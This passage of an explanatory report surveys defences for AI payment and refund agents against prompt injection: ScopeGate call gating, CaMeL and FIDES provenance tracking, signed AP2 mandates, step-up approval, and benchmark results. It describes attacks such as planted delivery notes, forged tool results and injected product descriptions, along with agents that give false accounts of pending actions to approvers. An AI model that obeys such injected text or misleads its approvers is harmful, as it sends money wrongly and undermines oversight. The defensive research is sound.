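4. Idempotency: the software must have attached an idempotency key, a label for one intended operation that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
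5. Default deny: the call runs only if it has passed every other stage, and any error counts as a refusal.

The customer's 80-dollar refund passes all five stages because the policy doesn't include delivery dates. To stop her, the shop's software would have to load only the orders of hers that qualify for a refund. It can identify those orders from the delivery records.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to get an unauthorised call past it, using tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names and strange amounts. The final version blocked all 48. An earlier version had accepted the value NaN ("not a number"). Ordering comparisons with NaN are false, so a rule that refused amounts greater than the ceiling didn't refuse it. The corrected rule requires the amount to be within the range, and NaN fails that test.

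He then had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and gave the model the reason for each refusal. The model proposed 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Nine other attempts were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

These numbers are small. If the 10 legitimate calls were a random sample, a true refusal rate as high as 26 per cent would be consistent with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the 29 unauthorised calls, the equivalent limit on the rate wrongly allowed is about 10 per cent. But neither set was a random sample, and the same person designed the control and its tests. A shop can learn more by reading the code, since ScopeGate's decision procedure is short and always gives the same answer for the same call.

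### Keeping the model out of the policy

Mellafe Zuvic argues that having a model write the policy for each conversation would defeat the policy's purpose, even though the model already has the customer's request. Suppose a planted delivery note says that the shop now sends refunds to a new account. The model may then propose that account as the destination. ScopeGate refuses the call if the shop fixed the permitted destinations beforehand. But if the model maintains the list, the same note can lead it to add the new account, and the call goes through.

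He applies this rule at every stage, so a model may not draft the policy in advance, fill it in at the start of a chat or update it later. Because the model can't write or change the policy, the reason for a bad call doesn't matter. ScopeGate would refuse the same payout even if somebody had tampered with the model during training.

*Progent* (2025) is less strict. It applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. A builder can write rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. A model can also propose rules for each request, then revise them after reading a tool result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injection in the tool result could cause the model to loosen the rules.

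### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

ScopeGate can't detect whether a permitted call came from the user's request or from a planted note. Provenance tracking is meant to do that. An early version is the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans and acts, and another, without tools, reads untrusted text.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose an employee at the shop asks whether order 4417 is late and what the customer wrote in the delivery note. The planner, known as the privileged model, receives her request and the tool descriptions. Before it has seen anything from the order, it writes the whole task as a short program. In simplified form:

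```
order = find_order("4417")
late  = order.delivered_on is empty and today > order.placed_on + 14 days
note  = quarantined_model("Summarise this note", order.note)
reply(late, note)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls `find_order` and stores the result in a variable whose contents the privileged model never reads. On the third line, it sends the delivery note to the quarantined model. If the note contains an instruction to issue a refund, the worst this model can do is return a false summary. The program doesn't call `issue_refund`, and nothing in the note can add that call.

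In a program that does make a payment, a false value could still end up as the amount or the payee. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these records capabilities, a different use of the word from capability gating. A value computed from other values inherits their records. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its arguments and their records to a policy, a piece of code that allows or denies the call. A refund policy could deny any refund whose destination came from a delivery note, even if the card number were valid.

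CaMeL doesn't stop outside data from influencing a choice that the program already contains. If the employee asked the agent to refund every order whose note reported a lost parcel, the program would include a refund, and a false note could trigger it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

### FIDES and the 2025 design patterns

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the previous result instead of writing the whole program at the start. This is how the ordinary tool-call loop works, but in FIDES the software also labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

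The model can open the variable, but the conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks payments and other consequential calls. The model can also send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A one-word answer can hardly carry an injection, so a policy may let the agent act on it. But if the question is whether a parcel is missing, a false "yes" could be enough to trigger a wrongful refund.

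Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn the same idea into advice for builders in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents.

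The most restrictive pattern is the action selector. The model responds to a customer's message by choosing one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to her last order, and never reads the result. A plan-then-execute agent does read results, but it must fix its list of calls before it sees any outside data. An injection can then change the text of an email the agent sends but can't make it send an extra one. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice, so that one malicious file can't affect how the agent reads the rest. The list also includes the dual LLM pattern and code-then-execute, which CaMeL follows.

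Context minimisation is the only one aimed mainly at a dishonest user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a car buyer who tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount. The software has the model turn her request into a database query, then deletes her message so that her arguments for a discount are gone when the model replies with a price.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Researchers often compare these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments that began with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed code inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes after each run, for example to see whether money has moved. An attack is therefore meant to count only if the agent's action was executed, but Costa and colleagues found a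 few cases in which the benchmark counted an attack that their software had blocked.

After correcting for such cases, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy checks and none with them. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
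|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks in every group except travel, but it still failed almost half of the banking tasks. In 7 of the 16 banking tasks, the agent must read some data before it can decide what to do. For example, it might have to open a file and follow the payment instructions inside. Once it opens the file, the software treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues say that most of FIDES's failures were intended blocks of this kind, though a user who only wanted a bill paid might reasonably see them as a fault.

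A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, giving the model only the previous version's success rate. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but only 72 per cent of the rewritten ones. Of the ten defences they tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

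Progent let through 7.7 per cent of the rewritten attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent and reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE, a newer system that tracks where data came from, reduced task completion by a similarly small amount. Ma is also the ROPE paper's lead author, so an independent comparison would be useful.

On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left the choice of action entirely to outside text, as an instruction to do everything on a to-do list does. An employee who tells the shop's agent to deal with the day's complaints is making this kind of request. The attacks succeeded in 87.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the two groups of more specific requests. Progent and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 per cent in every group.

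### Plans that involve several agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but a shop might have one agent that reads orders, another that issues refunds and a third that directs them. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL can fail in such a system even when it protects each agent separately. The order agent treats an attacker's note as untrusted data, but if the directing agent then copies the note into its message to the refund agent, the refund agent receives it as part of a trusted request.

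In a demonstration with GPT-5.2 and a simulated database of job applicants, a user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database passed through two agents without changing their plans, then led a third to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. They had switched off the policies that check argument values, so these results mainly show that an injection couldn't add a call. The results are weaker evidence that an injection couldn't change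 the payee in a call the agent was already making. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies as the program runs, so it may carry out several steps before it reaches one that it has to refuse. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program first. It maps every path the program could take and uses a model checker, a tool for proving properties of such maps, to test them against written rules. One of its rules for payments is:

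AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule therefore requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. Other rules can set the order of calls, so the shop could require every program to call `find_order` before `issue_refund`.

If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to rewrite the program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. The map is approximate, particularly where a program contains loops, and CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

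### The billing agent under both designs

The two designs protect the shop from different people. If a customer asks the agent to refund a stranger's late order to her own card, ScopeGate refuses the call because the order isn't on her list. CaMeL would probably allow it, because its design relies on the user being honest. The privileged model treats her message as a trusted request, and the order number and card as coming from a trusted source.

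Now suppose she types an instruction into the delivery note of her own 80-dollar order, which arrived on time. An employee later asks the agent for the status of that order, and the note leads the model to propose a refund to the card used for the purchase. An employee may refund any customer, so ScopeGate's policy for staff must permit every order number. The card is correct and the amount is below the ceiling, so the call passes. With CaMeL, the employee's request produces a program that only looks up the order, so no refund is made.

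Surapani and colleagues recommend that the software check, at the moment of the call, both what the person behind the request is allowed to do and whether the text that prompted the call was allowed to trigger it.

Even together, the two designs may fail to stop the original attack, in which the customer pastes a forged order record into the chat. Under CaMeL, she is again the trusted user. The forgery would have no effect if the program called `find_order` to get the real delivery date. But the privileged model reads her message before it writes the program, so it might treat the order as already checked and write a program that calls `issue_refund` without calling `find_order` first. ScopeGate would allow that call unless its list of orders excluded delivered ones.

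The shop could avoid this by writing the refund program itself. A model would extract the order number from the customer's message, and fixed code would do everything else. This design is close to the action selector, and the model would not decide whether the customer gets the money.

### The cost in completed tasks and time

The main objection to provenance tracking is that the agent gets less done. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several cooperating agents. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. Provenance tracking can also be slow. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), another system for authorising tool calls, CaMeL took significantly longer than simple filters, partly because its model has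 to write whole programs.

The loss is smaller with better models. With the two strongest that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points for CaMeL and less than 1 point more for multi-CaMeL. The builder also has to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model must write code for results it hasn't seen.

But better models also resist more attacks without help. GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that test adding CaMeL would have reduced the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and that every leading model has failed against some attacks in large adaptive tests. Per-call authorisation mostly avoids the loss of completed tasks, because comparing a few values takes very little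 time and doesn't restrict how the agent plans.

### Plans that can't change

An agent with a fixed plan may also be unable to recover when something unexpected happens. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VIGIL* with 959 attacks that used false tool descriptions, results and error messages. For example, a malicious tool might report a failure and recommend a "backup" tool that belongs to the attacker. Agents defended by fixed plans typically completed fewer than 12 per cent of their tasks under these attacks.

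Lin and colleagues' own system lets the agent explore several possible next steps and checks each against the user's request before committing to it. It more than doubled the share of completed tasks compared with the rigid defences, but about 8 to 12 per cent of the tool-based attacks still succeeded. The checker is itself a language model, so it brings back some of the risk that CaMeL was designed to remove.

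A billing agent probably needs less of this flexibility than a general assistant. Most refund requests follow the same few steps, and if `find_order` returns an error, the agent can pass the customer to a member of staff.

### Who writes the rules

Both designs depend on people writing correct policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees hold only if its hand-written rules are correct and complete. Progent's developers provide tools that check the rules for type errors and overlapping conditions. These tools can find contradictions, but they can't detect a missing rule, such as one about delivery dates that the shop forgot to include.

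Models can help write the rules, at some risk. CaMeLoT can translate a user's request into formal rules, and ordinary code then rejects any rule that names a tool the agent doesn't have. Mellafe Zuvic would not accept even a first draft from a model. His position is practical for a shop with three tools and a short refund policy, but it would be much harder to follow at a company with hundreds of tools and exceptions its staff have never written down.

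Hand-written rules can be wrong, as the NaN error in ScopeGate's early version showed. Someone also has to maintain them. If the shop extended its 14-day limit to 21 days and changed only the system prompt, the agent would tell customers they had 21 days while the software still enforced 14.

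## The view that a person must authorise each payment

A payment can satisfy every written rule and still be one the payer did not intend. Suppose the shopkeeper asks an assistant to pay a packaging supplier's 400-dollar invoice, and text planted in the invoice gives an attacker's account as the supplier's new one. The bank receives a valid login and a request for an ordinary sum. A rule that allowed payments only to known accounts would stop this payment, but it would also stop the first payment to every new supplier. The shopkeeper knows whom he meant to pay, and if the account looks unfamiliar he can ring the supplier.

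Some payment companies and security researchers therefore want the account holder to approve each consequential action through a channel the agent can't access. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases that agents make, is based on this reasoning. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" and every agent as a potential attacker.

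### Confirmation prompts

The simplest way to get consent is to ask the person before the agent acts, as Stripe expects for its refund tool. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running.

An approval prompt in the agent's own chat window gives weak protection, because a deceived agent may word the question misleadingly or, as in General Analysis's coupon demonstration, not ask at all. Kodathala and colleagues say an approval is useful only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that then runs. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *I-HITL* that approval fails as a safeguard when the agent can supply it.

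Common tools often do not meet these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten products that developers use to build and run agents. They were able to test whether the approved call was the one carried out in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the call intact, one did so partly, and four allowed it to change after approval. A developer who adds a confirmation step from one of these products may still have to check that the software sends the refund the person approved.

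### Approval of one exact payment

European rules for online payments already require such a link. The code a customer enters to approve a payment must be tied to one amount and one payee, the customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to every argument of a tool call in a program called Agent Step-Up (ASU), where "step-up" means asking for extra proof only when an action is risky.

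ASU runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control. When the shopkeeper's agent proposes the 400-dollar payment, ASU writes the call in a standard form, Δ, which includes the tool, all its arguments, the user and an expiry time. It then computes

h = SHA-256(Δ)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing 400 to 401, or one digit of the account number, gives a different fingerprint.

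ASU stores the call and opens an approval page on the shopkeeper's phone, showing the payee, the amount and the other arguments from the stored call. If he agrees, he unlocks a passkey, a secret key held on the phone, and the phone signs a message that contains h. ASU checks the signature and runs the stored call once. If the agent then submits a different amount or payee, the fingerprints don't match and nothing runs.

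Kodathala and colleagues tested four kinds of misuse after an approval, including changing the arguments and using one approval twice. All four succeeded in every trial when the approval covered only the session, and none succeeded against ASU. They also proved that a call can run only if the person approved that call. The proof assumes that the person decides from the details on the page, that only the phone's owner can register its first passkey, and that the page shows the same call the phone signs.

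An exact approval still fails if the person approves the wrong thing. To test this, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 AgentDojo attacks in which the agent gave a false account of what it was about to do. The approver was a program that compared what it was shown with the user's task. When it saw only the agent's account, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded. When it saw the page built from the real call, 3 per cent succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval.

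That improvement disappeared with a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared on the approval page, and the attack success rate went back to 54 per cent. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 5 per cent, so builders have good reason to leave the agent's own words off the page.

The approval page also needs to show enough detail. With a different simulated approver that sometimes missed discrepancies, a page showing only the payee and amount let through 20 per cent of attacks, compared with 6 per cent for the full page. The gap came from emails, where the harmful part may be the text or an extra recipient. For a refund, the equivalent detail is the order number, because a refund of 80 dollars to the original card looks the same whichever order it is for.

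All the approvers in these experiments were programs or language models, so the results don't show how often people would notice a wrong payment. The researchers also designed the system they tested. Approving payments on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with using a trustworthy approval screen on the agent's own machine, but no experiment let the attacker tamper with that screen.

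### Signed mandates in AP2

An approval page works when the person is available. AP2 also covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and donated it on 28 April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

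AP2 records consent in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card or account.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find running shoes for under 100 dollars, and it finds a pair for 95. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the shoes and the price. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code, not a language model. The user reads the details there and confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates with the user's key. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different purchase.

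The agent then sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the user's card. The provider checks it and returns a payment token limited to this purchase. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same purchase. Each check must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses agents for other work.

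If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates, which set conditions for a purchase instead of specifying the final one. The conditions can name the acceptable products and merchants and set a maximum price. When the agent finds a product and merchant that meet the conditions, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The open mandates identify this key, so a different agent can't use them. The companies involved receive both the open and closed mandates and check that the purchase meets the conditions relevant to them.

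| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | The items and the terms of sale | The amount, the payee and the card or account |
| Who signs when the user is present | The user, on the trusted surface | The user, on the trusted surface |
| Who signs when the user is away | The user signs the conditions and the agent signs the purchase | The user signs the conditions and the agent signs the payment |
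| Who checks it | The merchant | The credential provider, the payment network where there is one, and the merchant's payment processor |

AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then shows only that the provider vouches for the user's consent. One company may fill several roles, so the same provider could run both the agent and the trusted surface inside one app. How far the agent can influence the approval then depends on how well that company separates the two.

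Kodathala and colleagues attacked the link between approval and payment in version 0.2.0 of AP2's sample code, and the code's checks on signed conditions rejected every attack. Some protection still depends on the companies that use AP2. A limit on the agent's total spending works only if a company keeps count of earlier payments, and the sample approval screen doesn't always make clear which payee the user is approving.

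### A valid signature on an unintended purchase

The agent chooses the product before anyone signs. In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested whether an attacker could influence that choice. They built a shopping system on AP2's original design, which had separate intent, cart and payment mandates, and ran its agents on Gemini-2.5-Flash. In each trial, a user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use.

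The agent ranked products sensibly in ten trials without an attack. In ten more, a malicious merchant put instructions in a product description, and the agent ranked that merchant's product first every time. In six of these trials, the product clearly conflicted with what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In another ten, a malicious user tried to extract other people's data, and the agent disclosed another user's details twice. AP2's signatures don't address these disclosures, which call for an ordinary check on whose records a user may see.

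Debi and colleagues argue that the mandates would stay valid throughout, because a signature protects a purchase from later changes but can't show that the user would have chosen it without the attack. Aviv and colleagues make the same argument in a later analysis of AP2, which Kodathala and colleagues cite.

The trials measured rankings, not completed purchases. Users in this system still had to approve the basket, and a careful user would probably have rejected the wrong brand. Approval would have been less useful in the other four trials, where the product partly matched the request and the user might have had no reason to object. The study also used one task, one model from 2025 and injections written by hand, so its result of ten out of ten is weak evidence about newer agents.

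Under AP2, an injection may still lead an agent to a bad product, but the conditions the user signs are meant to limit the loss. If a user authorises one pair of shoes for up to 100 dollars, the agent may buy a worthless pair but can't spend more than that. Naming the exact products and merchants would give an attacker fewer options. However, the agent drafts these conditions, so a planted description could get a bad product onto the list before the user signs. The user would have to check the list carefully to spot it, which reduces the work the agent saves.

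### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them. An attacker can exploit this if a deceived agent keeps asking until somebody agrees. In the audit by Kodathala and colleagues, none of the seven products they could test for this limited how many requests an agent could make in one run.

They also simulated a person who became more likely to approve each successive request over a session of ten tasks. The table shows the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded, under their middle assumption about how quickly the person tired.

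| When the agent had to ask | Attack success rate per session |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| Before every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

Asking less often did slightly better than asking every time, but the ranking of the policies changed when the researchers assumed that people tire at a different rate. In the last row, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking. Asking about fewer actions therefore helps only if they include the ones an attacker would want.

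Limiting the number of requests also helped only partly. Repeated requests always succeeded against an imperfect simulated approver when there was no limit, and still succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials under ASU's limits.

Letting the person allow similar actions in future also reduces the number of approval requests. In ASU, this permission fixes the payee and expires after a set time or number of uses. In attacks that tried to switch the recipient, it cut the success rate from 20 per cent to zero for a simulated approver who read the page but missed some details. However, the rate rose from 30 to 70 per cent for a simulated approver who often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

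The shop's refunds would be particularly tiring to check. If 2 per cent of missing-parcel claims are false, an employee who reviews them all sees 49 honest claims for each false one. He would be right to approve nearly all of them, so he could easily approve the rest out of habit.

A company could avoid reviewer boredom by giving this job to a language model. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 recent models on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests when given only the agent's description, and 98 per cent when given a page built from the real call. They also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests presented on that page, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. A model could screen requests before they reached the employee, but the shop couldn't learn from the model's approval what the employee intended.

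### Whose consent a refund needs

The customer and the merchant must both agree to a purchase. AP2 records both decisions by having the merchant sign the checkout and the customer sign the mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for online shopping, says the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

A refund is paid with the shop's money. The customer with the 80-dollar order would readily approve the payment on her phone, sign a mandate and prove her identity with a fingerprint, but none of this would show that the shop agreed to pay her. AP2's two mandates don't show that either, because both cover purchases. The signed checkout can include a returns policy (one of AP2's examples promises 30-day returns), but it can't record whether a parcel later arrived.

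Somebody at the shop would therefore have to approve the refund. An approval page built from the tool call would correctly show the employee the order number, the 80 dollar amount and the card the customer paid with. He also needs the delivery date, taken from the shop's records and not from the agent's summary. With that date, he would reject the refund, though the business API could check the date without him. His judgement matters more when the records don't settle the question, for example when the carrier reports a delivery and the customer says the parcel never came.

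An account change needs the consent of the person who already owns the account. In the Instagram takeovers, Meta's assistant sent its code to the attacker's address. It could have asked the right person by sending a request for approval to the owner's existing address. That would not have helped owners who had lost access to that address, and account recovery services exist partly for them.

### Who bears the loss

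Consent also affects who pays when something goes wrong. Kiplinger, a personal finance publisher, compares using a shopping agent to giving someone else your credit card. If they buy the wrong thing, the bank still regards the purchase as authorised. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that when customers authorise an AI agent to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility".

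Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI agents. Its account of the banks' position relies on Painter, whose company sells identity checks, and it cites no law or card network rule. Banks may also treat an agent's mistake differently from a purchase caused by an attacker. Painter expects legislation eventually. Until then, he advises customers to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance, turn on alerts and contact the bank quickly about a wrong payment.

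AP2's specification does not cover how disputes are handled, but its mandates and signed receipts can serve as evidence of what the user approved and what the merchant sold. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says a dispute has to establish what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing payment standards from AP2, so the card networks will influence what counts as evidence.

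This evidence could count against the user. If a planted product description leads an agent to buy worthless shoes for 95 dollars when the user had authorised up to 100, the records will show a purchase within the agreed limits. The user would have a better case if the agent had exceeded those limits, because the merchant or the credential provider should then have refused the transaction.

If the shopkeeper had approved a payment to the attacker's account on his phone, an exact approval like ASU's would give his bank a similar argument. His signature would prove that his phone approved the payment, but the approval page could have shown him the wrong details. If the bank relied on the signature alone, it could make him bear a loss caused by a misleading page that somebody else designed.

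When the shop's own agent issues a wrongful refund, the shop will probably bear the loss at first, because the payment company did what its client asked. The shop could ask the customer to return the 80 dollars, but pursuing the money may cost more than the refund.

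## How far a model's refusals can be relied on

A shop that loses money on wrongful refunds needs to know how often its agent will issue them. Some people rely on the model to refuse, and expect training to make wrongful refunds so rare that a shop with a good model loses almost nothing. If they are right, the best current models should resist attackers who adapt and keep trying. Others would put a check in the business API or the agent's software. They expect some attacks on the model to keep succeeding, at a rate that depends on the model, the set-up and the attacker's effort, but they predict that a fixed check will stop every call it forbids, whichever model made it.

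Some studies that test these predictions count attempted calls, in which the model outputs a request for a payment, and a few count executed calls, in which the software makes the payment. Even an executed payment may comply with the policy.

### The contest at a simulated bank

The fullest record of executed calls comes from a public contest held between March and August 2026. Participants chatted with a payment agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it send money to a recipient its policy did not allow. The prize pool was $6,500, and 1,128 sessions produced 4,371 attempts. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed these attempts against 14 models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the authorisation check under test, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. Most of the data is public, so others can recompute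 the main results.

In one condition, the bank's software executed any transfer the model requested. In the other, ordinary code first checked each call against a written policy with five levels, much as ScopeGate does. The table shows how often the models requested a transfer in the condition without the check.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Replays with a transfer request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 10.9% |
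| 2 | Three named recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One named recipient, up to $500 | 0.1% |
| 4 | One named recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

The Level 4 figure is less alarming than it looks because the system prompt told the agent to process documented transfers to the approved recipient, and nearly all the requests named that recipient. Money went to anyone else in only 25 of 34,972 replays. Counting every attempted call as a successful attack would have greatly overstated the harm.

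Levels 2 to 4 give the fairest comparison, because there the policy allows some recipients and forbids others. Without the check, 140 of 76,842 replays (0.18 per cent) sent money to a forbidden recipient, compared with none of 69,297 with the check. The result is similar for the 68,970 replays that finished in both conditions, with 105 forbidden transfers without the check and none with it.

The check achieved this while allowing nearly all the calls it examined. It refused 187 of 25,640, mostly because of the recipient, and payments went through in 25,370 replays. Every message came from an attacker, so the test doesn't measure how often the check would refuse an honest customer.

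Code that checks recipients against a list should never let a forbidden one through, so the absence of failures mainly shows that the code worked. Because replays of the same session resemble one another, Uchibeke calculates the margin of error from the 790 original sessions. With no failures in those sessions, the true failure rate per session could still be as high as about 3/790, or 0.38 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

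### Forged results and differences between models

Most of the 140 forbidden transfers came from forged tool results, the trick that the shop's customer would use. In 103 of the contest's attempts, the attacker had typed a forged tool result with a false confirmation that the bank had already verified the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed these conversations in full without the check, 111 of 1,441 replays (7.7 per cent) ended in a forbidden transfer. Seven of the 14 models made such transfers, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. When the models received only the attacker's last message, the forgery succeeded in one of 532 replays.

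The contest results are much better evidence that recent models can accept a forged result than the 2023 bookshop demonstration. The overall rate also depends heavily on who entered the contest, since the forgeries came from only eight sessions and one session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers at Levels 2 to 4. A shop that chose one of those five might still not be able to rely on its refusals, because a model's behaviour at one level did not predict its behaviour at another. At Level 1, where any recipient was allowed, models made transfers in 0 to 42.4 per cent of replays, and ranking them by that share did not show which would make forbidden transfers at other levels. Uchibeke's argument against relying on the five is that they all still requested payments in at least a third of replays on a matched set of prompts, but this is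 a weak argument because most of those payments were allowed.

The replays probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because people wrote the messages for the contest's own agent and nobody adapted them to the 14 models. No attack at Levels 2 to 4 succeeded against more than five models, so an attacker who tailored the messages to one model might do better.

### Policy wording and the set-up

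The benchmark cannot show whether stricter policy wording makes the model request fewer transfers, although the first three levels seem to suggest it does. Each attack appeared at only one level, and the model's randomness setting also changed between levels.

At Level 5, the system prompt told the model to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. Without the guard, 5,362 of 22,320 replays ended in a payment. Uchibeke rightly leaves these out of the main result, because the models were following their operator's instructions. A shop could create the same risk by telling its agent that the payment system will catch any errors when that system doesn't check for them.

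Refusals also depend on how a test is set up. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 1.86 per cent across 34 models. The successes were concentrated in a few models, but not the same few in each of two rounds of testing. The study also tested whether models would carry out deletions they were authorised to make. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made none of 50 when the conversation was arranged one way and 26 of 50 when it was arranged another. If a model won't make an authorised deletion, its refusal to make an unauthorised one isn't evidence that it resists attack.

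*Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared six models. The share of interactions without a forbidden tool call ranged from 21 to 80 per cent. Much of that difference came from how often the models used tools at all. The Claude model called none in 74 per cent of its interactions, compared with 7 per cent for the DeepSeek model. Among interactions with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call ranged only from 11 to 24 per cent. A shop comparing models should therefore also measure how many legitimate refunds each one completes.

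### Cheaper models

A shop may choose a cheaper model for its billing agent because the agent handles many short conversations. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which the attacker presented a forbidden action as necessary to the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden call in 60.3 per cent of trials and the 15 flagships in 18.9 per cent. The rates for individual models ranged from zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

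These rates count attempted calls, and the test software blocked any real effect. The averages have no confidence intervals, and both groups include models with unusually high rates. The attacks came from one author's collection. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason for a shop to test the exact model it will use rather than rely on results for the same developer's flagship.

How an attack presents its request can matter as much as the model. In a separate set of trials, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden call 28 per cent of the time when the injection was crude and 100 per cent of the time when it made the call look like part of the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3 to 46 per cent.

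### What agents promise customers

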